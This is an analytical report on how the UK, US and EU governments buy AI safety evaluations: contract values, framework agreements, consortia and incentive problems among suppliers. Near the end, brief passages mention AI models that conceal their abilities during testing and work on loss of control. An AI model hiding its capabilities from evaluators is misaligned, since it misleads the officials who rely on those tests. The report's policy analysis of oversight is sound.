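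By the summer the institute was inviting competing bids. Deloitte won the contract for automated chemistry and biology benchmarks (DSIT, *AI Safety Institute*, 2024). Imperial College Projects won the contract for a laboratory trial testing whether AI makes synthetic biology accessible to non-experts (DSIT, *Human Uplift Studies*, 2024). The institute also bought a routine security service (DSIT, *Pen-Testing (ITHC) Draw Down Contract for the AI Safety Institute*, 2024).

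| Work | Supplier | Value | Procedure | Bids | Published dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-enabled biology evaluations | FutureHouse | £235,084 | Direct award | 1 | 5 February to 1 April 2024 |
| Cyber evaluation and advice | Pattern Labs | £293,151 | Direct award | Not given | 1 February to 25 April 2024 |
| Chemistry benchmarks and red-line knowledge | Signature Science | £148,897 | Direct award | 1 | Notice of 18 March 2024 |
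| Automated chemistry and biology benchmarks | Deloitte | £400,000 | Competition through a standing purchasing system | 4 | Signed 2 July 2024 |
| Laboratory uplift trial | Imperial College Projects | £210,281 | Competition through a standing purchasing system | 2 | Signed 6 August 2024 |
| Safeguard surveys | Faculty | £298,000 to £900,000 | Not given | Not given | 11 November 2024 to 31 March 2025 |
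| Penetration testing | Arcanum | £150,000 | Order under a government-wide framework | 14 | Signed 21 November 2024 |
| Chemistry and biology evaluations | Deloitte | £950,000 | Open tender | 3 | Signed 10 February 2025 |

DSIT changed at least two of the three direct awards soon after making them. The Pattern Labs contract started at £195,434. On 8 April DSIT amended the notice to show a new end date and a value of £293,151, an increase of exactly half. The amended contract lasted 12 weeks, so a flat weekly rate would explain the increase if the original contract lasted eight, but the amended notice does not give the original end date. If the rate was flat, the institute was buying experts' time, much as American cities do with lawyers. The Signature Science contract also grew, which took it over the value at which DSIT had to publish it on the national tendering service.

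Two changes in three contracts is well above the 0.375 in the example, but three contracts are too few to estimate a rate. Extending work on the same terms is also much easier than redesigning it. Still, the two cases suggest that UK AISI could change small contracts quickly when it dealt with one supplier directly.

Changing a larger, competitive purchase seems to have taken longer. Deloitte's July 2024 contract was for benchmarks covering "the full range" of relevant chemical and biological capabilities. Judging by the serial number, DSIT probably advertised about six weeks later for a supplier to help "deploy and expand" the institute's benchmarking suite. Deloitte won that work too, but not until February. The institute may have planned two stages from the start. If it did not, the first scope proved too narrow within weeks, and widening it took a new competition and half a year.

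A buyer can fix the subject of a study without fixing all of its design, as in the Imperial contract. Participants with different levels of biological expertise would attempt a laboratory task with help from an internet search, a leading language model or a human expert. DSIT expected the supplier to develop the trial "in close iteration with AISI". This lets officials influence the trial's validity at the design stage, when changes are easy to make.

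None of these notices shows whether the evaluations were any good. They leave out the deliverables, the acceptance tests, the award weights, the models the institute examined and the decisions that followed. The notices that have a field for award criteria list only "Price", but DSIT put the same word on direct awards with no rival bid, so it may have been a default entry. In the open tender, the winning value was exactly the £950,000 DSIT had estimated, which would be surprising if three firms had competed on price alone. The notices also contain errors. DSIT recorded FutureHouse as a small or medium-sized business in one notice and as not being one in the other notice of the same contract.

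Fourteen firms bid for the penetration testing, while none of the AI evaluations is known to have drawn more than four bids. Competition puts pressure on a fixed-price supplier only if the buyer can turn to another one. The institute has since also bought work on looser terms, including the £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK reported in DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*.

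### How quickly a specification goes out of date

A specification that is right when a contract is signed may soon become outdated. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR proposed measuring AI models by their "50%-task-completion time horizon", the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double about 3.3 times during a 12-month contract, so models at the end could handle tasks about ten times as long as models at the start could.

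Growth is measured from when officials write the statement of work, which is before the supplier begins. Six months of procurement followed by a year of work allows five doublings, a 32-fold increase. At the same rate, growth over an eight-week contract like FutureHouse's would be only about 40%.

Suppose an institute orders hacking tasks that take a specialist eight hours, at a time when the best models have an eight-hour time horizon, meaning they complete about half of such tasks. The test then separates stronger models from weaker ones. A year later the horizon is 80 hours, and the best models complete nearly all the tasks. The institute can still report that these models are capable, but it can no longer tell whether one is far more capable than another.

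METR has had this problem itself. The tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so it had to extend them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, to establish how long the tasks take, would need at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. That is comparable to UK AISI's whole £950,000 contract, and it excludes the cost of writing the tasks.

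Out-of-date elicitation is more dangerous than out-of-date questions, because people notice when scores rise on questions that have become too easy. If a contract prescribes last year's tools and computing budget, this year's model may score lower than it should, and officials may take the result as reassurance.

The tenfold figure is based on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software and many of which have answers that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models still lag on tasks that require judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The research group Epoch AI likewise found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and its *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder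 to verify. Specifications for cyber tests therefore probably go out of date faster than those for laboratory studies, although a tenfold longer horizon does not mean ten times the danger in any field.

The measurements are also uncertain, though the trend is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change either way would put the 12-month increase between about 8-fold and 13-fold. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to more than four months of progress at the current rate. An institute that uses METR's estimates to set the difficulty of its tasks could therefore start with a test that is already too easy. ErnestScribbler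 could not check whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time.

Progress could also slow down. METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months, or only about a 3.3-fold increase over 12 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure still implies about tenfold. Buyers don't need to know which forecast is right, because even a threefold increase would mean that many tests near the limit of what models can do when the contract begins are no longer useful.

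### Work that suits a fixed scope

Writing test questions suits a fixed scope if the buyer orders them in small batches. The buyer can have its own experts answer a random sample, reject questions whose answers are easy to find online, and refuse payment for those with disputed answers. It can also require that the best public model on the delivery date answer no more than, say, half the questions correctly. The supplier would then bear the risk that models improve before delivery, and would charge heavily for that risk over a long contract. If a batch is due in eight weeks, the supplier can probably predict progress well enough to offer a reasonable price.

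Hosting is even easier to buy this way. A contract can state how many test runs a system must handle at once, how often it may fail and who may see the data, and the buyer can check all of this as the work goes on. Expert grading also suits a fixed-scope contract, provided the buyer slips in answers that its own staff have already graded.

Running a human trial suits a fixed-scope contract better than its complexity suggests. Once researchers have registered their outcomes and method, as Hong and colleagues did for their virology trial, changing the plan midway would damage the result, so a fixed scope protects validity. The design stage needs more freedom, so a government could buy the design first and order the trial separately once the protocol is final. However, the models in the trial will still be months old when the results arrive.

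UK AISI's clearest example of a fixed-scope contract is for penetration testing, in which security specialists try to break into a client's software. The institute wanted tests of up to 20 applications a year under CHECK, an established British standard for this work. The contract covers ordinary software, not AI models. Because CHECK already defines a competent test, the institute did not have to write its own definition. AI red-teaming has no equivalent standard that a buyer could cite in a statement of work.

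## Framework agreements and other flexible contracts

A buyer can settle terms with suppliers first and define each piece of work as the need arises, instead of specifying a whole project months ahead. This should suit AI evaluations, since officials can write the order after they have seen the model. The UK and US governments have both tried this on a large scale. UK AISI committed £5 million to one supplier, while the Pentagon signed agreements with 79 vendors but appears to have ordered nothing from them.

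### How the arrangements work

A framework agreement usually closes its list of suppliers once the buyer has chosen them. A dynamic purchasing system is an electronic list that any qualified supplier can join at any time. The American blanket purchase agreement resembles a framework. According to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, it is not a contract because it sets terms and prices for future purchases but the government buys nothing until it places an order.

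"Other transactions" are deals that Congress lets certain agencies make outside the ordinary procurement rules, often to develop prototypes. Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a federal laboratory and an outside partner do research together rather than one buying from the other. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and premises but may not pay the partner.

| Arrangement | Who may join | How work starts | Who owns the results |
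|---|---|---|---|
| Framework agreement | Suppliers chosen in the original competition | A direct order or a short competition among them | Depends on the framework's terms and the order |
| Dynamic purchasing system | Any qualified supplier, at any time | A competition among registered suppliers | Depends on the terms of each order |
| Blanket purchase agreement | Vendors chosen at the start, unless the government reopens the list | A request for proposals to those vendors | Depends on federal data-rights rules and who paid for development |
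| Other transaction | Often any firm that answers an open call | Negotiation with the firms selected | Negotiable |
| CRADA | Any partner the laboratory accepts | Both sides sign a research plan | Negotiable, though the government keeps a license to inventions |

Ownership of the test materials affects the quality of later evaluations. If the supplier keeps the test environment, the institute may have to pay again to run it on the next model. If the supplier may resell the questions, a developer could buy and train on them. The institute should settle both points before it chooses a supplier, while it still has other bidders.

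Buying under standing terms can still take weeks or months. Registering on RM6200, the British government's purchasing system for AI, can take up to 15 days, according to a Home Office notice in Stotles' *Artificial Intelligence as a Service Delivery Partner*. In *Test and Evaluation Services*, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) advertised less than 90 days from start to finish for an order under its testing agreement. Other transactions can be faster. CDAO's *Acquisition* describes one that took 47 days from the call for submissions to the award. But that award went to a company run by two people who wrote a war novel together, hired to encourage the department to adopt new technology, so the case is weak evidence about evaluations.

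All the award times here are longer than the 30 days of early access under the American classified process. To test an unreleased model in that time, an institute needs an order already in force that lets it specify the tasks later, not just a list of approved suppliers.

### UK AISI's £5 million research partner

UK AISI seems to have this kind of flexibility in a contract that DSIT signed on 1 July 2025 with Rethink Priorities UK, the British arm of a research nonprofit. The contract's title refers to the cyber and autonomous capabilities of AI models, but the published scope is just "high quality research and evaluations" to inform decision-makers about AI security risks, their impacts and ways to reduce them. The notice lists no models, tests, deliverables or end date. The contract itself may be more specific, but a scope this broad would let the institute replace one hacking test with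 another without a new competition.

The contract is a call-off from RM6200. DSIT filed it under a heading for contracts awarded without a published call for competition, which is misleading because 18 suppliers bid, 13 of them small or medium-sized. That is far more bidders than the institute's earlier evaluations are known to have drawn. The purchasing system alone cannot explain the increase, because the institute had also used a standing system for Deloitte's first benchmarks and Imperial's laboratory trial. The larger budget probably helped, and more firms may work on cybersecurity than on AI-assisted biology.

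DSIT gave quality 70% of the marks, price 20%, and social value (wider public benefits such as jobs and training) 10%. If DSIT scored prices in proportion to the cheapest bid, a bidder that scored ten points out of 100 higher on quality than the cheapest bidder could charge up to 54% more and still win or tie. In the earlier example of junior and experienced red-teamers, the experienced team would lead by 76 points to 62 before social value. These weights give suppliers good reason to offer their best people, provided the officials who mark the bids can recognize them.

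The value doubled from DSIT's initial estimate of £2.5 million, and DSIT did not explain why in the notice. The institute may have added a second phase or set a ceiling that it did not expect to reach. Either way, it committed more to one supplier than the eight earlier contracts described above were worth together, which was at most about £3.3 million. The notice is evidence of strong competition for the contract, but DSIT published it two days after signing, too early to show whether the evaluations were good.

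UK AISI also considered its own commercial framework and began early market engagement for it in January 2025. No tender or award seems to have followed. In March 2025 the institute held an industry day in London (DSIT, *AISI Industry Day*, 2025). It invited firms that could develop evaluations, run studies with human participants or build simulated networks for hacking tests. It also wanted specialists in safeguards and in elicitation, including elicitation by further training a model. It did not invite firms that sell, install or integrate ordinary AI products, because they already had other ways to reach government buyers.

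A specialist framework could have let the institute check these skills once instead of in every competition. It could also have excluded firms that appeared after the list closed. DSIT told firms that attending the event would not put them on an approved list, and less than four months later it placed the £5 million order through RM6200. RM6200 attracted 18 bidders, so the institute may have had little need for its own list, at least for cyber work.

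### The Pentagon's agreement for AI testing

In February 2021 the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which later became part of CDAO, invited proposals for AI testing services. GovConWire's *DoD Issues Potential $250M AI Evaluation Support Contract RFP* (2021) reported that JAIC planned to sign up 15 to 25 vendors and finish by July. So many firms applied that officials postponed the awards to late November, according to SAM Daily (2021). The agreement took effect on 27 January 2022, nearly a year after the invitation. JAIC announced 79 vendors, 44 of them small businesses, and offered buyers a guide to intellectual property to help them draft their requirements.

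CDAO's *Test and Evaluation Services Blanket Purchase Agreement Ordering Guide* (2022) sets a ceiling of about $249.5 million over five years and a limit of $15 million per order. Any federal agency could use the agreement without a fee. Before placing an order, officials had to prepare a work statement, a cost estimate, market research and funding papers. Agencies outside CDAO also had to send a draft for review, which took four or five working days. For orders above $3,500, the contracting officer then had to invite all the vendors to bid, and CDAO recommended giving them ten days.

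Orders under this flexible agreement could still be quite rigid. CDAO preferred fixed prices and wanted work statements detailed enough to support them. Officials could pay for suppliers' time only if they explained in writing why a fixed price was unsuitable. The guide's advice on monitoring contractors was "Don't inspect the process, just the outputs". That works for a test tool that either runs or fails, but it is poor advice for elicitation, because the report may not reveal a weak effort. An order written this way would have the same weakness as a fixed-scope contract.

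The agreement's performance reports could, however, have improved quality over time. Officials had to write one for any order of $1 million or more, and later buyers could consider a vendor's past work, so a vendor that expected more orders would have had a reason to do good work even where the contract could not require it.

This depended on there being orders. As of November 2025, HigherGov's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) Test And Evaluation (T&E)* showed $0 spent through the agreement, almost four years after it began. HigherGov's *W52P1J22A0073*, the entry for the agreement with Scale, also shows 0% of the ceiling used. HigherGov is a commercial tracker and may have missed orders, and its main entry wrongly gives the $15 million limit on each order as the ceiling for the whole agreement. Still, an agreement in regular use would probably show some spending.

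The Pentagon did buy AI testing in these years. In November 2022, ten months after the agreement began, CDAO's testing directorate issued a separate open call for tools to test image-recognition models (IC News' *CDAO issues JATIC T&E software challenge* (2022)). In February 2024, CDAO gave Scale a one-year contract to develop ways of testing large language models. According to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon's path for testing* (2024), the work included test sets withheld from the models, reference answers written with help from military insiders, and several layers of review. Scale already held one of the 79 agreements, but if HigherGov's figures are right, CDAO awarded this contract outside it.

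CDAO also ran a quicker way to buy, the Tradewinds marketplace. Vendors submit a five-minute video, a panel assesses it, and any defense buyer can then negotiate with the firms that pass. Tradewinds' *Year in Review* (2024) reports more than $200 million in awards in fiscal year 2024, with an average of 51 days to award and 88% going to firms that do little traditional defense business. The marketplace covers all kinds of AI and data products, so these figures do not show how much testing buyers bought through it. But officials who could use either route had an obvious reason to avoid the older agreement, which took nearly 90 days.

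The vendor list may also have been a problem. Proposals were due in March 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. Tradewinds' *Test and Evaluation (T&E) Services Blanket Purchase Agreement (BPA)* says that the government reviewed its needs and decided not to admit new vendors in fiscal year 2025. A firm founded to test language models could therefore have joined RM6200 but not the American list.

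### Hosting and confidential testing at CAISSI

CAISSI needs a simpler kind of flexibility, because new models with published weights keep appearing and it needs somewhere to run them. In early 2026, when the center was still called CAISI, NIST asked companies whether they could host such models. Hansen reports in MeriTalk, a government technology outlet, that suppliers would have to set up new models quickly, handle sudden increases in use, show that the models ran accurately and keep no data from the tests. NIST hoped to choose a supplier between April and June.

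A separate purchase for each model would be too slow. NIST lists two Z.ai models released 59 days apart in 2026, GLM-5.2 on 16 June and GLM-5.3 on 14 August. CAISSI can instead set the standard of service in advance and name the models later. Accuracy should be checked separately, because a host that compresses a model or configures it badly can lower its scores. The ban on keeping data helps protect secret test questions.

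CAISI used a CRADA for work that would have been much harder to specify. On 27 March 2026 NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced joint research with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for computing on data its users cannot see. They will use OpenMined's PySyft software to work out how to evaluate AI when the model, data or benchmark must stay confidential. If this succeeds, an agency might run a classified benchmark on a company's unreleased model without either side revealing its confidential material to the other, which could improve both access and validity.

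The announcement includes no deadlines, deliverables or terms for who will own the results. Since a federal laboratory cannot pay its CRADA partner, OpenMined has to cover its own costs, and CAISI has little leverage if OpenMined puts other work first. A CRADA is therefore better suited to research the partner already wants to do than to testing that must be finished in time for a model release.

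### Open calls in the US Air Force

The best evidence on whether a buyer should specify less comes from the US Air Force's research awards to small firms under the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program. In its conventional competitions, the Air Force states the technology it wants. In one call, quoted in Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, it asked firms to "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials". From 2018 it also held open competitions, in which firms proposed their own ideas.

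*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studies the two types of competition, which ran at the same time. It compares firms that narrowly won a competition with firms that narrowly lost the same one, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike. Comparing all winners with all losers would mislead, because better firms tend to win. A 2022 draft by Howell and colleagues applied this method to records from 2003 to 2019.

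In *Opening up Military Innovation*, Howell and colleagues find that winning an open competition made firms more likely to gain defense contracts outside SBIR, which they treat as a sign that the military adopted the firms' technology. Winning also increased the firms' venture funding and patenting. Winning a conventional competition had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, but it did raise a firm's chances of winning more defense SBIR contracts, which they interpret as favoring incumbents.

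According to an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2021), open calls also attracted firms that were on average almost ten years younger and half the size of other applicants, and less likely to have worked for the department before. The better results might therefore be due to the firms rather than the openness of the calls. Howell and colleagues think openness matters in its own right, partly because awards also increased innovation in conventional competitions with less specific topics.

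The study measures innovation and adoption, not the quality of testing. A firm can attract investors and still be a careless evaluator, and its investors may also own shares in AI developers. The results are most relevant where an institute needs new ideas. An open call might uncover a danger that officials had overlooked, or a better elicitation method. It would be less useful for comparing two models, because each supplier would design its own test and the results would be hard to compare.

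### Incumbents, competition and unspent money

Critics of flexible contracts worry that officials will keep choosing firms they know. *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) tested this on public works in Italy, where officials had to hold an open auction for contracts above a certain value but could more easily decide whom to invite for those below it. By comparing contracts on either side of the threshold, the study found that discretion made the same firm more likely to win repeatedly, but the outcomes the study could observe did not get worse and may have improved.

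Officials may have invited firms back because the firms did good work. But a public works department can see whether a road is late, whereas an AI institute may not notice weak elicitation. The institute could rehire a firm for years because its reports are clear and punctual. Discretion is therefore riskier for evaluations than for Italian roads, unless the institute tests suppliers with planted flaws or has a second team check their work.

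The Air Force and Italian studies also concern different kinds of flexibility. Narrow topics favored incumbents in the Air Force, while repeat winners became more common in Italy when officials could choose the bidders. A buyer can leave the topic open and still let anyone bid, which is close to what UK AISI did with RM6200. But the competition ended when the institute signed the contract. Rethink Priorities UK could then learn how the institute works and build its own tools, which would make it hard to replace halfway through.

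The institute could have kept some competition by giving two suppliers £1 million each and reserving the other £3 million for whichever did better. It would then have paid twice for tools and security arrangements, and neither supplier could have planned on the full amount. For work as hard to judge as elicitation, having a second supplier to turn to may still justify these drawbacks.

Unused agreements cost vendors money even if the government spends nothing. If each of the Pentagon's 79 vendors spent $20,000 on its proposal, the total was about $1.6 million to join a list that brought them no recorded work. Small specialists can least afford this and may not bid next time. A guaranteed minimum order would reassure them, but the buyer would have to pay for that work even if it didn't need it.

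Agencies also learn less from flexible contracts than they could. GAO found that the Pentagon committed over $16 billion to prototypes through other transactions in fiscal year 2024 without knowing how many led directly to production. In its 2026 review of AI purchases, GAO found that none of four agencies systematically collected lessons from them, such as which testing requirements to put in a contract. An AI institute could start by recording how long each order took to begin, how often the plan changed and whether a later check found anything the supplier had missed.

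## Consortia

A thorough evaluation may need virologists, red-teamers and software engineers, and few organizations employ all three. Governments therefore often work with groups of organizations, but the word "consortium" covers very different arrangements. The EU AI Office pays teams of suppliers that bid together for a contract. The US AI Safety Institute Consortium is a body whose members advise the government without pay. France's INESIA links public laboratories that the state already funds.

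### The EU AI Office's tender

On 28 April 2025 the European Commission announced that it would seek outside help in assessing general-purpose AI models. The contracts are worth €9,080,000 in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Werner's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reports that the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, and that bids were due by 25 August.

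The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six lots, five for particular risks and one for software. It connects the work to the Commission's powers under the AI Act to monitor compliance (Article 89), evaluate models (Article 92), and ask a provider to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability (Article 93). A contractor's weak test could therefore lead the Commission to leave a dangerous model on the market.

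| Lot | Subject | Value | Known suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI; subcontractors GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp |
| 2 | Cyber offense | €2 million | Capgemini (lead), Wavestone, LNE |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million | Not known |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI as a subcontractor; lead not known |
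| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group, TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford |
| 6 | Software for testing models as agents | €1.08 million | Not known |

The first winners announced their selection in February 2026. FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes three years of work on Lot 1. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026) reports that the sociotechnical project began with a meeting in January and will run to the end of 2028. The project started about five months after the bid deadline, a wait similar to UK AISI's for its £950,000 chemistry and biology contract.

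The cyber lot seems to have taken much longer. Capgemini (2026), a French consulting and technology company, announced on 5 November that it would lead the team, more than 14 months after bids were due. It gave no start date, so work may have begun before the announcement. If it didn't, the team started three months after the Commission gained its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Cyber is also probably the field where tests go out of date fastest.

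### Fixed tasks and work on demand

All five risk lots involve the same tasks, in varying amounts. The suppliers hold workshops with the AI Office to agree on a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. They build new evaluations that stay private to the Commission, and fit existing public ones into the same framework. They also write a standard procedure and reporting template, and regularly brief officials on new models, incidents and elicitation techniques.

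These tasks address several weaknesses of an ordinary fixed-scope contract. The workshops let officials and experts correct a poor threat model before anyone builds a test on it. Thresholds agreed in advance make it harder to dismiss an alarming score. Private tests are harder for developers to train on, and the reporting template should help another team repeat the work. However, each risk lot includes its own template, so the AI Office could end up with five formats unless it coordinates them.

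Red-teaming, uplift studies and other complex evaluations are done "ad hoc and on demand". This arrangement is something like a framework agreement added to the fixed program, and it should make the evaluations more timely.

The budgets limit how often the AI Office can use this option. Lot 1 provides €600,000 a year for six organizations, or €100,000 each if they share it equally. UK AISI's laboratory uplift trial with Imperial cost £210,281, about 14% of Lot 1's total budget. Paying specialists to establish how long 50 very long tasks take could use roughly 40% of Lot 2's budget, based on the earlier estimate of more than $1 million. UK AISI's £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK is worth well over half as much as all six EU lots combined.

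As of early December 2026, none of the teams appears to have published an evaluation. This is little indication of the quality of their work, because the new tests are meant to be private and most of the contracts have about two years left. The EU's experience so far is therefore evidence about how to assemble a team, but not yet about how well the team tests.

In *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, Woollacott (2026) suggests that the cyber program could lead to mandatory technical audits before powerful models are deployed in the EU. Under the tender itself, however, contractors only support the AI Office in using its existing powers, and the Commission still makes the decisions.

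The European Commission also plans a more permanent EU evaluation capacity. In a 2026 press release, it promised a dedicated call to establish this capacity, which would cover cybersecurity and should be operating in 2027. If that happens, the private tests and procedures from the present contracts may be more useful than any single evaluation, provided the Commission has secured the right to pass them on.

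### Why teams may do less than their members could

In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Holmstrom studied groups of people who produce a single result when nobody can verify who contributed what. A member who works harder does all of the extra work but shares the benefit with everyone else. Holmstrom proved that if the members divide exactly the value they produce, no way of dividing it will induce all of them to do the efficient amount of work.

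Suppose three firms share the value of a result equally, and each hour a firm works raises that value by €100. The first hour costs the firm €1 because someone is free, the second costs €2, and so on as the firm takes people off other projects. The team's net gain is highest if each firm works about 100 hours. But each firm receives only a third of the €100, so it stops at about 33 hours, and the team's net gain is about €8,300 instead of €15,000.

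With six firms, each stops work at about 17 hours, and the net gain is about €9,200 out of a possible €30,000. That is only a tenth more than a team half the size achieves, although the possible gain is twice as large.

The Commission doesn't pay suppliers a share of an evaluation's value, so consortium members mostly share the credit. A good evaluation helps all six organizations in Lot 1 win their next contract, including any that contributed little. The example probably exaggerates the problem, since specialists who work together for three years can see who isn't doing their share, and several of these organizations are nonprofits whose staff care about the result.

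Holmstrom's remedy is for someone outside the team to withhold payment if the result falls short. The buyer could offer each of the three firms €10,000 if the result is worth €30,000, and nothing otherwise. Working the full 100 hours costs a firm about €5,000, so it will do so if it expects the others to, but it will slack if it expects them to slack. The buyer must also be able to tell whether the result is good enough, and for elicitation it often can't. The remedy suits Lot 6 better, because officials can check whether the software runs.

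The Commission's standard contracts impose a milder collective penalty by making the members of a joint bid jointly and severally liable, so the Commission can hold any member responsible for another's failure. This gives members a reason to check each other's work, and a virologist is more likely than a contract officer to spot a bad virology test. Subcontractors are not liable to the Commission in this way, so the members that hire them have to supervise them.

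### Lead contractors and named responsibilities

A lead contractor can reduce free-riding by paying the other firms for specific pieces of work and keeping the remaining profit. It then has a financial reason to find out which firms are doing too little. But it also has a reason to hire cheaper people, the problem Hart and colleagues identified in contracting out. The buyer can limit this by naming key staff in the contract and requiring approval to replace them.

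A lead also simplifies coordination. If six organizations all deal directly with one another, they have 15 relationships to manage, but if they all work through one of them, they have only five. Simpler coordination matters most when an order is urgent. If each organization in turn takes three working days to review a report, the reviews take 18 working days, which is most of a 30-day access period like the American one. A contract for on-demand work should therefore let the lead send findings to officials before every member has approved the wording.

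Separate deliverables make it easier to see who did what. In the Lot 1 team, FAR.AI does AI safety research and red-teaming, and Equistamp provides evaluation engineering. SecureBio (2026) describes its work in four areas: supplying existing biological tests, writing new ones for scenarios nobody has covered, checking test quality against human experts' performance, and building the infrastructure to run the tests. If its questions have wrong answers, the AI Office will know whom to ask. However, SecureBio would apparently be checking the quality of tests it wrote, so the AI Office would do well to have another member check a sample.

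The team's other responsibilities are less clearly divided. SaferAI contributes risk modeling, GovAI contributes threat modeling, and Nemesys Insights contributes expertise on all four kinds of CBRN threat. If the team overlooks a way of making a chemical weapon, any of the three might reasonably say that another should have caught it. Nemesys is also the only organization with a stated specialty in chemical, radiological or nuclear threats, so the team's coverage of those threats may depend heavily on one subcontractor.

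Someone has to be responsible for a consortium's final finding as well as for the parts, and the lead is the obvious choice. Even when responsibilities are clear, the parts may not fit together. For example, a good set of questions is of little use if the engineers run it with poor tools. If each of six parts is sound 95% of the time and they fail independently, all six are sound only about 74% of the time.

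Dividing the work into lots creates a similar gap between teams. A model that conceals its abilities would presumably fall to the loss-of-control team in Lot 3, but it would also make the hacking tests in Lot 2 and the biology tests in Lot 1 unreliable. No team's contract covers the whole problem, so the AI Office needs enough technical staff to notice it and pass methods from one team to another.

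### Joint bids and the number of rivals

Joint bidding increases competition if the members could not have bid alone, and reduces it if they could have. Dividing the EU tender into lots probably helped small specialists, because a nonprofit that knows about biological threats did not have to find partners for cyber offense and disinformation. Within a lot, the scarcest skill still limits the number of complete teams. If only two available firms can write good biological evaluations and each joins one team, the buyer can receive at most two complete bids, however many red-teamers and engineers want the work.

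An auction model gives a rough estimate of how much a buyer could lose when competitors bid together. If bidders' costs are spread evenly between €1 million and €2 million, and competition pushes the price down to the second-lowest cost, the average price is €1.4 million with four bidders and about €1.67 million with two. If four firms form two teams, each team must save about €270,000 by working together for the buyer to be no worse off. In the EU tender, the value of each lot was public, so weaker competition would probably have led to more junior staff or fewer tests rather than a higher price.

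The supplier pool seems to be small in some fields but not in others. The DSIT contract for research on cyber and autonomous capabilities drew 18 bids in 2025. Three months later, a contract to review UK AISI's risk assessment methods went to the only bidder. The notice on Find a Tender, the British government's tendering service, gives the reason as "absence of competition for technical reasons". The institute may have wanted one particular team, but a second opinion would be especially useful in a review of an evaluator's methods.

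A consortium can bring scarce experts together, but it doesn't increase their supply. Pay and career choices also limit that supply. In 2025, Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, warned that regulators need "real experts" but that EU member states are losing technical staff to better-paying technology companies, according to the Future of Life Institute. Outside suppliers recruit from the same pool of people, and some of these suppliers also work for AI developers.

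### One supplier for two governments

The EU program uses some of the same organizations as the American and British ones. SecureBio had already won a contract from CAISI, as the American center was then called, when it joined the EU consortium. It describes the EU work as its second major government contract for biological threat evaluations. FAR.AI works on two of the EU's six lots and also worked with UK AISI on the tests of models that hide their abilities.

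Sharing suppliers has advantages. Virologists' time is expensive, but once they have answered a set of questions to provide a human baseline, two governments can compare models against it for little more than one would pay alone. If the supplier finds a tool that draws out more of a model's ability, it can also use that tool in later projects for other clients, unless the first client keeps the method secret.

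But the governments may also share the supplier's mistakes. SecureBio will bring its Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test on which o3 outscored most virologists, into the Commission's framework. The trial by Hong and colleagues showed that such scores need not carry over to novices' laboratory work. A government that relied on the test alone could therefore overestimate the danger, and a second government that used the same test would appear to confirm that estimate. Governments could also underestimate the danger if all of a supplier's tests omit the same route to a weapon.

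The Commission's demand for new private evaluations only partly solves this. A leak of the American questions would not expose the European ones, but the same experts may write both sets with the same attacker in mind. A buyer could ask a shared supplier to disclose which threat models and methods it has reused, then pay an outside team to start from a different threat model. For biology, a government laboratory might be the only outside team available.

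### The US AI Safety Institute Consortium

The US AI Safety Institute Consortium was much larger and had a much looser purpose. NIST launched it in February 2024 with more than 200 members, and it grew to over 280. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, along with universities, civil society groups and companies that use AI. Members signed cooperative research agreements, so the government could not pay them. Members were to help develop guidance on red-teaming, capability evaluations, risk management, security and the labeling of AI-generated content.

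A consortium can improve evaluations by gathering what practitioners already know. A developer may know why a test fails on its models, and a hospital may know which errors would harm patients. Broad membership also makes a standard more likely to be adopted. But a consortium is a poor way to commission a particular test, because no member has promised to deliver it by a given date.

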